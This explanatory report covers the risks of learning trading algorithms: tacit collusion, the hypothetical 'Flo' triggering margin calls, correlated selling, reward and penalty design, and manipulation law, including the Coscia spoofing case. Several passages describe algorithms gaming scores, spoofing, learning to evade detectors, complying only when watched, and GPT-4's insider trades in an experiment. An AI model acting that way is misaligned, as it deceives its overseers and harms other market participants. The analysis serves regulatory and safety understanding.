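Such a mistake would normally hurt only the trader who made it. In the two-trader game, if one trader drops from 4,000 shares to 3,000 while the other stays at 4,000, the first loses £1,000 and the second gains £4,000. But if both make the same mistake, each gains £2,000. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity", and they call the version based on threats collusion through "artificial intelligence".

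The two mechanisms respond differently to market conditions:

| Change in the market | Collusion through threats | Collusion through excessive caution |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer informed traders | Increases | Increases |
| Less noise trading | Increases | Decreases |
| More weight on future profits | Increases | Changes little |

A regulator therefore couldn't rely on reducing noise in a market, since that might replace one kind of collusion with the other. More competition between informed traders reduces both kinds.

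### What other traders lose

In the simulations, more collusion went with lower liquidity, larger pricing errors and less informative prices, whichever mechanism produced it. Colluding traders correct less of a mispricing because they trade less. In the two-trader game, the price is £12 too low. Competing traders buy 8,000 shares in total and raise it by £8, while colluding traders buy 6,000 and raise it by £6, so the people who sell to them receive £2 less a share. Dou and colleagues measure informativeness as the variance of informed orders divided by the variance of noise orders. If the traders always scale their orders to the size of the mispricing, the drop from 8,000 shares to 6,000 lowers this measure by 44%.

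A firm is unlikely to notice anything wrong, because its algorithm is earning good money with modest orders, which also look prudent to a risk manager. If the firm does find out, it may not object. A firm or regulator could check for collusion by running the algorithms in a simulator, forcing one of them to place a large order, and seeing how the others respond. If they all switch to large orders in the next round, the threat of retaliation was keeping their orders small.

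### How far the collusion result carries over

Aaron Brown (2025) argues in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* that "collusion" is the wrong word, because it means a secret agreement and Dou and colleagues deny that there was any agreement, communication or intent. They instead define collusion by behaviour, as traders earning more than competition would allow when each could gain in the short run by deviating at the others' expense. They acknowledge that earlier researchers might not count the excessive caution as collusion. The label matters a great deal in court, but it does not change the low price the sellers receive.

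Training time is a more practical objection. Hao Yang (2025), in conference slides on *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, describes the research question as how the algorithms behave "once learning has stabilized". Learning can take a long time to stabilise. A table with ten levels for each of the three inputs and ten possible order sizes has 10,000 entries, and each trade updates one of them. Updating every entry 100 times takes at least a million trades, which is about 4,000 years of daily trading or ten years at one trade a minute. A firm can train its algorithm in a simulator first, and a neural network can generalise from fewer examples. But an algorithm that learned restraint alongside copies of itself may not show the same restraint against another firm's algorithm.

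The informed traders in the simulations also all use the same learning method and inputs, whereas real firms build their models separately. However, the Bank of England has pointed out that firms may come to rely on a few open-source or vendor-provided models, or converge on very similar designs of their own.

Critics can also argue that excessive caution merely results from careless learning. With an α of 0.01 in the earlier example, a single loss would lower the estimate only to £11,600, and the program would continue to place large orders. Dou and colleagues reply that collusion persisted across a broad range of values for α and for how quickly the programs stopped experimenting. Their simulations support that, but a firm that trained its algorithm more carefully would have a reason to place larger orders, because these earn more when everyone else is too cautious. Collusion through threats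 should be more likely to survive improvements in the algorithms, since a better learner would discover that large orders provoke retaliation. But it also requires markets with little noise, and if most real markets are too noisy, only collusion through excessive caution, the more fragile mechanism, remains.

### "Flo", an algorithm that profits from instability

In his 2024 speech, Hall described an imaginary trading algorithm called "Flo", a neural network that makes money by predicting other people's orders. Flo trains among other learning agents and is rewarded only for profit. Sudden shifts in supply and demand hurt an algorithm that trades on what assets are worth, but Flo can learn to benefit from them. Hall asked why Flo would not then try to make these shifts larger or more frequent.

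Flo could do so by triggering a margin call. Suppose every 100,000 shares sold lowers the price by £1, and every 100,000 bought raises it by £1. A fund owns 500,000 shares, bought with borrowed money, and must sell them all if the price falls to £90. Flo can short up to 200,000 shares.

On an ordinary day the price is £100. If Flo shorts its full 200,000 shares, the price falls to £98 and nothing else happens. Flo sells and buys back at the same average price of £99, so it loses only its trading costs. Then bad news lowers the price to £92. Shorting 200,000 shares now takes the price to £90, which forces the fund to sell, and the fund's sales push the price to £85. Flo sold at an average of £91 and buys back at an average of £86, so it makes £1 million. The price ends at £87, a total fall of £13, compared with £8 from the news alone.

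The trade is worthless on ordinary days, so a firm that reviewed months of calm trading might never see it. Hall made the same point about Flo, whose incentive to amplify a shock might stay hidden until one arrives. He recommended stress-testing for such hidden incentives as well as for losses. In this example, a simulation that started from £92 and included the indebted fund would reveal the behaviour.

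Hall called the analysis an extended thought experiment and said that he was not seeing these risks in the market at the time. Flo would face several obstacles. Crises are rare, so it would have few examples to learn from outside a simulator. It would have to predict roughly when the fund must sell. If other investors thought the shares were worth £92, they might buy enough at £89 or £88 to leave Flo with a loss. Human traders with the same incentive face these obstacles too, as well as laws against market abuse. Hall suggested training algorithms on those rules, which would be another way of changing their objective.

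The Bank of England's April 2025 warning that models might learn to make stress events more likely is a more cautious version of the same idea. It describes what could happen if firms gave advanced models more autonomy, and adds that such models might exploit weaknesses in other firms' trading strategies in ways that trigger or amplify price movements. The Bank also described how AI could make markets more resilient, though these benefits are as conjectural as the danger. Better use of data could improve risk management, so that price moves less often catch firms with borrowed money unprepared. A fund with a good warning system might have borrowed less, and Flo would then have had nothing to trigger at £90. Citing the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, the Bank added that investment managers could use AI to tailor portfolios to each client,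 which might make investors' holdings less alike.

### Selling together without gaming anything

Trading algorithms can cause a crash even if none of them is designed to. Suppose ten firms use models that each have a 1% chance of wrongly signalling a sale on a given day. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least five firms sell by mistake on the same day is about one in 40 million. If all ten use the same model, it is one in a hundred. Each model may be following its objective as its designer intended, and each firm's decision to use it may be reasonable. The damage comes from many firms making the same error at once, a risk that no single firm's score measures.

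Hall expects neural networks to increase this overlap. He argues that markets are diverse partly because human traders have limits and each notice different things. He thinks that once firms agree on the best design and can process all the available data, they will have little financial reason to pay for a different model. He also expects crowding to make firms borrow more, as Khandani and Lo suggested it had before August 2007. He compares this to the 1990s, when banks and funds hired mathematicians to pursue similar trades until Long-Term Capital Management almost collapsed in 1998. He acknowledges that AI traders might be as diverse as human ones, especially if they use different data and time horizons.

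Even simple programs that learn nothing can amplify a fall in prices. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices dropped by more than 5% in a few minutes and rebounded almost as quickly. A joint report by two US regulators described a program that followed a fixed rule, selling about $4 billion of share index futures at a pace set by recent trading volume, without regard to price. Fast traders bought the contracts and traded them back and forth, which increased the volume, so the program sold faster.

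Correlated selling needs different remedies than Flo does. Penalising manipulation in one algorithm's objective would not stop ten algorithms that don't manipulate the market from selling at the same time. Less borrowing, more varied models and trading pauses could help with both problems.

### What the Bank of England is studying in 2026

Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI in finance and called for AI-specific stress tests. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the accusation in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). She wrote that firms did not appear to have adopted advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole system, but that the risks were likely to increase, potentially rapidly. The Bank was already analysing AI scenarios to inform its broader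 stress tests, and was working with other central banks to simulate when AI trading agents might herd. Reuters covered the letter in *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) when Parliament published it on 16 April. The "testing" of trading agents was research still in progress, and the letter reported no findings from it.

*Project Logos* (2026), a joint project of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank, has agents based on language models manage portfolios in a simulated market. According to a BIS poster, the researchers will compare these agents with rule-based ones, look for what makes them act alike, examine whether they amplify stress, and test interventions. The project was still under way when the BIS updated its description in June 2026.

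Language models may herd for different reasons from Q-learners, because much of their behaviour comes from their instructions and earlier training. Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, had language models trade against one another in a simulated market and found that they consistently followed the strategies they were given. Firms could therefore create some variety by giving the same model different instructions. But if many firms ask for a similar strategy, this consistency will make their trades more alike.

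In her 30 June speech *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), Breeden said that agents that respond alike to the same triggers could amplify volatility, especially if their objectives drift from their original goals. She asked whether markets need the equivalent of a kill switch to limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She also doubted that a human could realistically approve every action an agent takes.

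The Bank of England found in its July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* that trading firms were still using more autonomous forms of AI mainly for lower-risk tasks such as research and coding. Firms might rely on them more directly if they began to outperform older models in tests. Bank staff were studying agentic trading, and the Bank asked in the report whether regulators could see and contain the collective behaviour of such systems.

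The same report gives a recent, observed example of amplification. After war broke out in the Middle East in February 2026, hedge funds cut positions they had financed with borrowed money, which amplified swings in UK government bond yields. The Bank attributed the effect to borrowing and did not mention AI. It also warned that a small number of hedge funds were following similar, heavily leveraged strategies in several countries' bond markets. Learning algorithms that adopted the same trades would add to this existing problem. Regulators can measure and limit the borrowing without knowing how the algorithms work.

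## Adding risk, penalties and rules to the objective

A firm can try to stop its learning algorithm from gambling or manipulating prices by changing the score, the actions the algorithm may take, or what it learns about the law. Each change rules out some bad strategies, and usually some honest profit too, but further training can still find bad strategies that the change missed.

### A reward for return and risk together

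The Sharpe ratio is awkward as a training reward because it describes a whole record, while the learner needs a reward after each trade. Moody and Saffell, in *Reinforcement Learning for Trading*, trained their systems on a differential Sharpe ratio, which estimates how much the latest return raised or lowered the running ratio. The program keeps a running average of returns, A, and of squared returns, B. After a new return R, the reward is

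D = [B(R − A) − ½A(R² − B)] / (B − A²)^(3/2)

The program then updates the averages, adding η(R − A) to A and η(R² − B) to B. The smaller η is, the longer old returns influence the averages. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Portfolio Allocation* (Sood, Papasotiriou and colleagues, 2023) used 1/252, because a year has about 252 trading days.

Suppose a strategy's monthly returns have a standard deviation of 2%. The table gives the reward for its next return, depending on whether it has so far averaged a gain or a loss of 1% a month.

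| Next month's return | Reward after an average gain of 1% | Reward after an average loss of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| −10% | −12.81 | 0.31 |
| 0% | −0.31 | 0.31 |
| +5% | 1.25 | 5.00 |
| +10% | −0.31 | 12.81 |

After a good record, D discourages large bets, as Moody and Saffell intended. But it also scores a 10% gain no higher than earning nothing, because a big gain raises the standard deviation. After a bad record, D no longer discourages large bets. A 10% loss scores the same as earning nothing, so a coin flip between gaining and losing 10% has an average reward of 6.56, compared with 0.31 for earning nothing.

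In Moody and Saffell's main test, a system trained on the differential Sharpe ratio switched between the S&P 500 and Treasury bills from 1970 to 1994. Its Sharpe ratio after trading costs was 0.83, compared with 0.63 for a Q-learning system and 0.34 for holding the index. The test compared learning methods, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the new reward. Sood and colleagues cite later work that found the differential Sharpe ratio gave steadier returns than a profit reward.

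*Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) points out that D only approximates the Sharpe ratio, which may mislead the learner, and proposes a way to train on the exact ratio. That removes the approximation error, but the exact ratio also rewards giving up large gains and betting more after losses.

### Selling insurance against rare losses

*Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, 2002) shows how a manager with no skill can use options to get the highest possible Sharpe ratio. A call option gives its owner the right to buy at a fixed price, so someone who sells a call on shares they own gives up any gain above that price in return for a fee. A put option gives its owner the right to sell at a fixed price, so someone who sells a put insures the buyer against a fall.

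In the paper's main example, an index fund has a Sharpe ratio of 0.631. Selling calls raises it to 0.731, and selling both calls and puts raises it to 0.743. No combination of options could raise it above 0.748. For each unit of the index, the two-option portfolio sells 0.77 calls with a strike price 12% above the index's starting level and 2.58 puts with a strike price 12% below it.

| Index | Index fund | Index fund that also sells the options |
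|---|---|---|
| Rises 30% | +30% | +22% |
| Unchanged | 0% | +5% |
| Falls 30% | −30% | −75% |

The fund has given up part of its gains in its best years and taken much larger losses in its worst ones, and its Sharpe ratio has gone up. Goetzmann and colleagues also calculated the ratio for an imaginary analyst who always knew which companies would do best within each industry. From 1981 to 1999 she would never have had a losing year, but her ratio would have been only 4.26 because her gains varied so much.

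Short records make the problem worse. Suppose a fund keeps its money in safe bills and sells insurance that costs it half its capital in one month out of a hundred, on average. The fair premium is 0.5% of capital a month, so the fund's expected profit above the risk-free rate is zero. It has a 70% chance of going three years without a claim, in which case its return will have been exactly 0.5% above the risk-free rate every month, so its excess return will have a standard deviation of zero and its Sharpe ratio will be infinite.

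Goetzmann and colleagues cite a Dallas hedge fund, Integral Investment Management, that boasted the industry's highest Sharpe ratio in 1998 and had apparently sold this kind of insurance on share indexes. The Art Institute of Chicago lost nearly $43 million in the fund. Banning options would not keep a learning algorithm from the same strategy, because it can produce a similar pattern of returns by trading the index itself, for example by buying more each time the price falls.

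### A measure that resists gaming

Goetzmann, Ingersoll, Spiegel and Welch (2007), in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures*, set out the conditions under which a score can withstand these tricks. Rácz (2019), in *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data*, gives the formula:

Θ = 1 / ((1 − ρ)Δt) × ln( (1/T) × Σ [(1 + rₜ) / (1 + fₜ)]^(1 − ρ) )

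Here rₜ is the fund's return in period t, fₜ is the risk-free return, T is the number of periods and Δt is the length of each in years. The parameter ρ measures how much the investor dislikes risk. The result, Θ, is an annual rate. A fund with a Θ of 3% is worth as much to this investor as a safe asset that pays three percentage points more than the risk-free rate.

The formula has four properties that block particular tricks. It always rises with returns, so a 10% gain always scores higher than no gain. It is concave, so each extra pound of gain adds less to the score than the one before, and borrowing to take bigger bets doesn't raise the score by itself. It adds up the periods separately, so the best bet this month doesn't depend on last month's returns. Its power form makes it consistent with standard theories of how markets price risk.

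With ρ set to 3, the insurance seller's long-run score is about −11.5% a year, well below the zero that safe bills alone would score. But over three years without a claim, it scores +6%. That is much less impressive than an infinite Sharpe ratio, but it still doesn't reflect the risk of a crash, because the formula uses only recorded returns and the record contains no crash. A search over many strategies would pick out the lucky insurance sellers, just as it picks out lucky ticker rules.

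The measure also depends on choosing ρ well. The designer is supposed to set it so that someone with no special information does best by holding the benchmark, usually a broad index. If the index beats safe bills by 6% a year with a standard deviation of 16%, ρ should be about 2.3. A trader with no skill can raise the score by borrowing to buy more of the index if ρ is too low, or by holding some cash if it is too high. Rácz reports that values from 2 to 4 correspond to funds that invest between 1.75 and 0.75 times their capital.

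In the measure's name, "manipulation" refers to the score. Like any score based only on returns, Θ leaves the purpose gap where it was.

A firm can also spoil a good measure by the way it uses it. Since 2002 the ratings company Morningstar has compared funds with others in one of nine style groups. According to *Box Jumping* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024), about 35% of funds that switched group got a higher rating and only about 15% got a lower one, a pattern that did not exist before 2002. Pay is even harder to protect from gaming. *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* proves that unskilled managers can game any pay scheme meant to reward superior performance, even one with delayed bonuses, clawbacks and penalties for bad results. A firm could train its algorithm on Θ and still pay the people who choose among its algorithms in a way that favours hidden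 insurance selling.

### Why a large fine may not deter

The score needs information about conduct to narrow the purpose gap. The simplest approach is to deduct a penalty for manipulation. Suppose manipulation gains £60,000 each time, the firm or a regulator catches it 5% of the time, and being caught costs £1 million. The expected penalty is £50,000, so manipulation still earns £10,000 on average and a profit maximiser will continue. Stopping it requires a penalty above £1.2 million or a chance of being caught above 6%.

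A higher penalty can also lead the algorithm to favour schemes that are harder to detect. Suppose the firm raises the penalty to £1.5 million, which makes the original scheme lose £15,000 on average. A less detectable version gains only £40,000 but is caught 2% of the time. Its expected penalty is £30,000, so it earns £10,000 on average, the same as the original scheme did before the increase.

Rare penalties are also hard to learn from. An algorithm that manipulates 20 times during training has a 36% chance of never being caught, and so learning that manipulation carries no penalty. Designers can fix this in a simulator, where they know what the algorithm did, by charging the expected penalty for every manipulation instead of a large fine at random. But they then have to recognise every case of manipulation themselves.

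### Constraints instead of prices

A penalty puts a price on misconduct, and an algorithm will pay that price when the opportunity is good enough. If a crisis raises the gain from manipulation to £600,000, none of the penalties above will deter it. Constrained reinforcement learning instead sets a limit that profit can't buy off. The learner tries to

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

J is expected profit, as before. C is the expected total of something else the designer wants to limit, such as the number of manipulative episodes, and d is the most the designer will accept. A common training method maximises J(π) − λ(C(π) − d) and adjusts λ during training. λ rises while the algorithm exceeds the limit and falls towards zero while it stays below it. In effect, training searches for a penalty high enough to keep the algorithm within the limit, so the designer doesn't have to guess it.

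If d is above zero, the learner will use its allowance where doing so is most profitable. An algorithm allowed one manipulative episode in a hundred days would use it on the day when it is worth £600,000. The limit also applies only to episodes the firm can detect. If the firm detects 5% of episodes, a limit of one detected episode permits about 20 real ones. Training enforces the limit only under the conditions it covers, so the algorithm may break it in a crisis unlike any in its simulator.

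A separate program that checks each order before it reaches the exchange avoids this last problem, because it doesn't depend on what the algorithm has learned. According to the survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), US and EU rules already require limits on orders before they are sent, a way to shut the algorithm down, and surveillance for manipulation. The survey recommends that trading agents also plan within explicit risk budgets. Checks on individual orders work best for things a program can measure immediately, such as an order's size or the total amount at risk. Spoofing is harder to block because it depends on a sequence of orders.

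### Charging for price impact

A firm can also charge the algorithm for moving prices, on top of its actual trading costs. In the earlier example of the trader who bought 4,000 shares in four orders, sold them all at once and made £400, a charge of 5p for every share bought or sold would have removed the whole profit. But the charge also adds 10p to the cost of honestly buying a share and later selling it, so the algorithm will pass up every honest opportunity worth less than that.

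A charge that targets price impact more closely can create new distortions. Tsaknaki and colleagues describe non-linear price impact as a possible source of manipulation, and a non-linear charge raises a similar problem. If the charge rises with the square of an order's size, to discourage large orders, splitting an order for 4,000 shares into four equal ones cuts the charge by three-quarters. If the charge rises more slowly than the order's size, the algorithm will combine small orders into large ones. A firm can avoid both problems by charging for total purchases over the day, but if it subtracts sales from that total, the algorithm can push the price up by buying in the morning and avoid the charge by selling in the afternoon.

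A penalty for moving the price would also fall on an analyst who buys £10 shares that she believes are worth £12, even though her buying moves the price in a useful direction. The firm could avoid penalising her by charging only for the part of the price change that later reverses. But it would have to wait to measure that part, and would still have to separate the effect of its own orders from everything else that moved the price.

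### Waiting longer before scoring

A longer scoring window corrects the false profit that an algorithm shows while it holds shares at a temporarily high price. In the worked example of the fund that bought a million shares, a score taken after the price had returned to £100 would have shown the loss from holding on. But an algorithm that had bought ahead of the fund and sold while the fund was buying would have made a real profit of £200,000. It would keep that profit however long the firm waited, because it no longer owned shares that could fall in price. The same is true of a spoofer who has sold her shares.

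Waiting longer to score trades also makes skill harder to measure. Suppose a trade gains 0.1% on average and the share's daily returns have a standard deviation of 1%. If the firm scores each trade after one day, it needs about 400 independent trades for a t-statistic of 2. If it waits 20 days, and the gain doesn't grow in the meantime, it needs about 8,000. An algorithm that profits honestly from brief price differences may then look no better than chance, and the firm may shut it down.

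Windows that are too short also hurt investors, even when managers are honest. *Implications of Sharpe Ratio as a Performance Measure in Multi-Period Settings* models a manager whose pay depends on the Sharpe ratio over a shorter period than the investor cares about. The investor loses a significant amount even when the two periods are not very different, and loses more when high returns tend to follow low ones. Whatever the window's length, the manager has a reason to adjust risk before it ends.

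### Limiting what the algorithm can do

Taking away actions is the most reliable way to prevent a known trick, but it can be expensive. Byrd's restricted agent, which could not place waiting orders, made less than 1% of the unrestricted agent's profit, and some of the lost profit would probably have come from honest trading.

A milder limit lets the algorithm place waiting orders but requires it to leave them for a minimum time, perhaps a second. A false bid then carries a real risk that someone will accept it. The rule would also cost market makers money. Suppose a market maker bids 5p below a share's value and gains that 5p when somebody sells to it. If the value drops by 20p while the bid is locked in, the market maker loses 15p instead. If this happens on more than one purchase in four, the bid loses money on average. The market maker will then have to bid lower, so everyone who sells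 to it will get a worse price.

The algorithm can respond by placing its false bids further from the current price, where few people will accept them within a second. Those bids should also mislead fewer traders, so the limit may still reduce the harm.

### Training on the rule book

All these repairs require a designer to turn the law into numbers. Hall suggested that a trading algorithm might learn from the rules as regulators wrote them. He cited a 2022 paper in which the AI company Anthropic trained a language model to follow a written list of principles, called a constitution. The model criticised its own answers against these principles, and training moved it towards answers that complied. Hall proposed that regulators or exchanges could require a trading algorithm's constitution to include their rule book, although he was unsure that this was necessary, since human managers already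 have to ensure that their algorithms comply.

He expected each firm to adapt the rules to its own model. Each firm would have to update the training whenever the model's behaviour differed from what regulators intended. It would also have to keep reinforcing the rules, because neural networks can forget earlier training when they learn something new.

The method is easiest to apply if the trader is a language model, which can read a rule and compare a planned order with it. Most learned trading models process only prices and quantities, so they cannot read rules. For those, a language model could review the orders in a simulator and mark any that appear to break a rule, and training could then penalise those orders. This detector would have more knowledge of the law than Byrd's, though the trader could still learn to exploit its gaps.

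Tests of Hall's proposal on trading models are hard to find. *ReguSim* (2026) examines a weaker version, in which language models trade in a simulated market with the text of the rules in their prompts but no training on the rules. Some models are told to maximise risk-adjusted returns while obeying every rule, some that their bonus depends entirely on profit, and others to maximise profit while avoiding detection.

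One measure in *ReguSim* shows how hard it is to test compliance. *ReguSim* counts a decision as "aware" if the model's explanation contains a word such as "comply", "rule" or "limit", but warns that this measures stated attention to the rules and does not prove that the trade was allowed. A model could pass by mentioning a limit order without considering any rule, or by discussing a rule in order to get around it. GPT-4's insider trades in Apollo Research's experiment are another reason not to mistake knowledge of the rules for compliance.

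### Obeying the rules or avoiding detection

Hall wanted firms to test whether an algorithm values compliance itself "rather than just not getting caught". It is hard to train an algorithm to value compliance without also rewarding it for avoiding detection. Suppose one algorithm never manipulates the market, and another manipulates only when the detector would miss it. Neither is ever penalized, and the second makes more money, so it scores higher when training rewards profit minus penalties. Xintong Wang and Michael Wellman trained a spoofer to pass as a market maker, which shows that hiding is possible. They built the disguise into its training, so their result doesn't show that hiding arises by itself.

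To test whether an algorithm complies only to avoid detection, a firm could run it twice in the same simulated market, once with surveillance and once with clear signs that surveillance is off, changing nothing else. An algorithm that trades honestly in the first run and manipulates in the second was avoiding detection. If it trades honestly in both, it may comply regardless of surveillance, or it may have recognised the second run as a test. Such recognition is a realistic concern for language models, which can read descriptions of these tests, but much less so for a small program like Byrd's.

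A firm can also keep one detector out of training and use it only for checking. Breaches that this detector finds and the training detector missed are a sign that the algorithm has learned the training detector's weaknesses. If the firm then uses the second detector's readings to retrain the algorithm and remove these breaches, that detector becomes part of the score, and the firm needs a third one for checking.

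## Why laws based on intent fit these algorithms badly

If an algorithm manipulates a market despite its firm's checks, regulators may be unable to prove an offence. Buying, selling, placing a large order and cancelling it are all lawful in themselves, and under much of manipulation law they become unlawful only because of the trader's intent. A learned strategy can place the same orders as a deliberate fraudster even though everyone at the firm intended only to make a profit.

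### What US authorities have to prove

Rauterberg (2025) writes in *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation* that manipulation in US law has two main elements, a manipulative act and scienter (a guilty state of mind, which here means intent). Rauterberg, a law professor who worked with Shearer on the benchmark experiments, thinks a person who deliberately traded as the profit-seeking program did in those experiments would plausibly have broken the law.

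Even proof of intent may not be enough for liability without a proven effect. In November 2018, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) lost a case against the trading firm DRW and its founder, Don Wilson. *Legitimate Yet Manipulative* (Fletcher, 2019) explains that the court refused to treat intent as sufficient without proof that the conduct had made the price artificial or the market less efficient. A program that moves a benchmark with genuine purchases could therefore escape liability because either intent or such an effect is unproven.

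Congress banned spoofing in futures markets in 2010 and defined it as placing a bid or offer that the trader already means to withdraw before anyone can trade against it. In guidance issued in May 2013, the CFTC said this requires intent "beyond recklessness". Even recklessness requires departing so far from ordinary care that it is very difficult to believe the person was unaware of what they were doing. A firm that released a learning algorithm without checking whether it spoofed might be reckless and still not be guilty of spoofing.

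Two neighbouring bans in the same law do not require intent. A trader can break the first by recklessly disrupting orderly trading in the closing period, when an exchange sets the price at which contracts settle. The other prohibits buying above the lowest available offer or selling below the highest available bid, whatever the trader's state of mind, although the CFTC does not apply it where software automatically matches the best price. Congress could leave intent out of this rule because anyone can compare a trade with the best available price, but no such comparison identifies a false bid.

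The legal risk is therefore greater when an algorithm learns to manipulate a benchmark than when it learns to spoof, at least in futures. The CFTC treats the windows in which price agencies collect trades for an index as closing periods. If a manager saw an algorithm repeatedly overpay in such a window and left it running, the CFTC could argue that the manager was reckless. It could not rely on the price change alone, because under its guidance a substantial effect on the settlement price is not by itself a violation.

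### How prosecutors proved Michael Coscia's intent

Michael Coscia, a futures trader, received a three-year prison sentence for spoofing and fraud with programs he had commissioned. *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), Judge Kenneth Ripple's opinion upholding the conviction for a federal appeals court, describes one round of trading in copper futures. Coscia offered to sell five contracts at 32755 (in the exchange's price units), above the market price. He then placed large orders to buy at 32740, 32745 and 32750. Other traders saw strong demand, and his five contracts sold.

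Coscia next bid for five contracts at 32750 and placed orders to sell 184 contracts at slightly higher prices. The market fell, he bought his five contracts one price step below where he had sold them, and the program cancelled the large orders. The round took about two-thirds of a second. Over ten weeks in 2011, he placed more than 450,000 large orders and made $1.4 million, about $3 per large order.

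The spoofing charge depended on whether Coscia had intended to cancel the large orders when he placed them. A high cancellation rate could not prove that intent because, as he argued, high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders. Prosecutors instead compared his large orders with his small ones and with other traders' orders.

| Measure | Coscia's large orders or overall trading | Comparison |
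|---|---|---|
| Orders filled on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 0.08% of large orders | 35.61% of his small orders |
| Large orders left open for more than a second | 0.57% | 65% for other high-frequency traders |
| Average order as a percentage of average trade | 1,592% | 91% to 264% for other traders |

The programmer, Jeremiah Park, gave more direct evidence when he testified that Coscia had asked for programs that would act "like a decoy" and "pump" the market. The programs cancelled large orders after a set time, usually milliseconds, when part of a large order was filled, or when the small order was completely filled. Together, these conditions made a large order very unlikely to be filled. Ripple concluded that Coscia had placed the orders intending always to cancel them. By contrast, a trader who places a stop-loss order wants it to trade if the price reaches a certain level.

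The Hedge Fund Journal's *Spoofing Conviction Upheld* cautions that the decision may not show that statistics alone can support a conviction, because the court also relied on Park's testimony. In a case involving an algorithm that learned to spoof, prosecutors could produce statistics like those in the table but would have no witness like Park.

Coscia gave a different account of his method, saying he had noticed on his screen that more trading occurred when one side of the market was larger than the other. Byrd's agent learned much the same pattern from practice. The jury could disbelieve Coscia partly because he had told somebody what the programs were for. Byrd's agent had only a table of expected rewards, which contains no such statement of purpose.

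US courts have since confirmed that spoofing can also be prosecuted as fraud. In August 2025, the same appeals court rejected an argument by three former JPMorgan traders that their false orders had not misrepresented an essential part of the bargain, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Seventh Circuit Holds Spoofing Is Fraud*. But fraud also requires intent, so a fraud charge doesn't solve the problem of a strategy that nobody intended.

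### Evidence about a strategy nobody wrote

A neural network's code contains no line that cancels a bid when it is about to be filled, so investigators would have to look at how the firm built and tested the algorithm. They might find that the reward counts profits on outside contracts, or that the list of actions includes one that is mainly useful for spoofing. An engineer could have an innocent reason for either choice, but would have to explain it.

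The training environment also matters, because an algorithm cannot learn manipulation from a replay of past prices. In *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?* (2020), Takanobu Mizuta stresses that his program discovered manipulation in a simulated market, although he had not intended it to. A firm that trains its algorithm against simulated traders makes the same discovery possible. But firms also use such simulators legitimately to measure trading costs, so using one is weak evidence of a bad purpose.

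A firm or an investigator could learn more by experimenting on the finished strategy. Suppose the algorithm holds shares and places 10,000 large bids in a simulator. Sellers would have filled 2,000 of these bids if they had stayed in place for one more second, but the algorithm cancels 1,990 of those 2,000 first. The experimenter then reruns the simulation with the algorithm unable to sell its shares, and the algorithm stops placing large bids. These results would be good evidence that the bids served to help the sales and were not there to be filled.

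It would still be evidence about the program, which cannot be convicted. A company's intent ordinarily has to come from the people who act for it, so what they learn after the launch may matter more than their original aims. If a compliance officer reports these results and the head of trading leaves the algorithm running, someone at the firm now knows what the bids do. A court might not treat that knowledge as intent to spoof, but it would make the prosecution's case much stronger.

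This gives a firm a reason not to investigate, because it won't receive the damaging report if it never runs the experiment. A legal duty to test removes some of that advantage by making failure to test an offence in itself.

### European rules based on effects

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation relies less on intent. An order or trade can be manipulation if it gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price, or if it fixes the price at an artificial level. A trader has a defence if they had a legitimate reason and followed a market practice that the regulator accepts. The UK kept its own version of the regulation after leaving the EU. Under either version, a regulator could act against a firm whose algorithm had learned to spoof if it could show that the algorithm's bids were likely to mislead. Criminal offences of market manipulation, which can lead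 to prison, generally still require intent.

Effects can be hard to define too. *EU market abuse regime*, a paper on the website of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, argues that the regime cannot give clear answers to basic questions and is becoming more ambiguous as markets change. Every large order changes what other traders believe about demand, and the regulator has to decide when that impression is false. If the order was later cancelled, the obvious test is whether the trader ever meant it to be filled. A test based on effects can therefore still depend on intent, either to establish the effect or to decide whether the trader had a legitimate reason.

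*AI Trading and the Limits of the EU Enforcement Regime* warns that self-learning agents could commit market abuse, including tacit collusion, without prior human intent. The effects test does not easily cover the kind of collusion that Dou and colleagues simulated. If two algorithms each buy 3,000 shares when competition would lead each to buy 4,000, they send no false signal, because both orders are meant to be filled. Competition law usually requires an agreement or some form of coordination between firms, and the algorithms had neither.

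### Duties to test and supervise

Regulators can also penalise a firm for poor controls without proving manipulation. MiFID II, the main EU law on investment firms, requires firms that trade by algorithm to test and monitor their systems, limit the orders those systems can send, and make sure nobody can use the systems to break the market abuse rules. The UK inherited similar requirements.

In February 2026, the EU's securities regulator, ESMA (2026), published a briefing for the national authorities that enforce these duties, because they had been supervising testing, governance, outsourcing and pre-trade controls differently. The briefing also touches on artificial intelligence. It is not binding, and firms don't have to explain departures from it, but the law firm CMS, in its summary *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, advises treating it as a clear statement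 of what supervisors expect.

The briefing makes it harder for firms to avoid these duties by keeping a person involved. A strategy counts as algorithmic trading if a program decides even one feature of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, without human intervention. According to Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence ESMA supervisory briefing*, this can be true even when people control the overall trading process and its risks. The briefing's text on RegAlert explicitly includes strategies driven by machine learning.

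The UK also requires financial firms to make a senior manager responsible for each part of their business. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, the regulator can penalise the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it, without proving that the manager intended the breach. Suppose two firms run identical algorithms, and both turn out to spoof. One manager ordered tests, investigated the warnings and shut the algorithm down within a day, while the other never asked for a test. The second manager is far more likely to be penalised, although neither wanted the algorithm to spoof.

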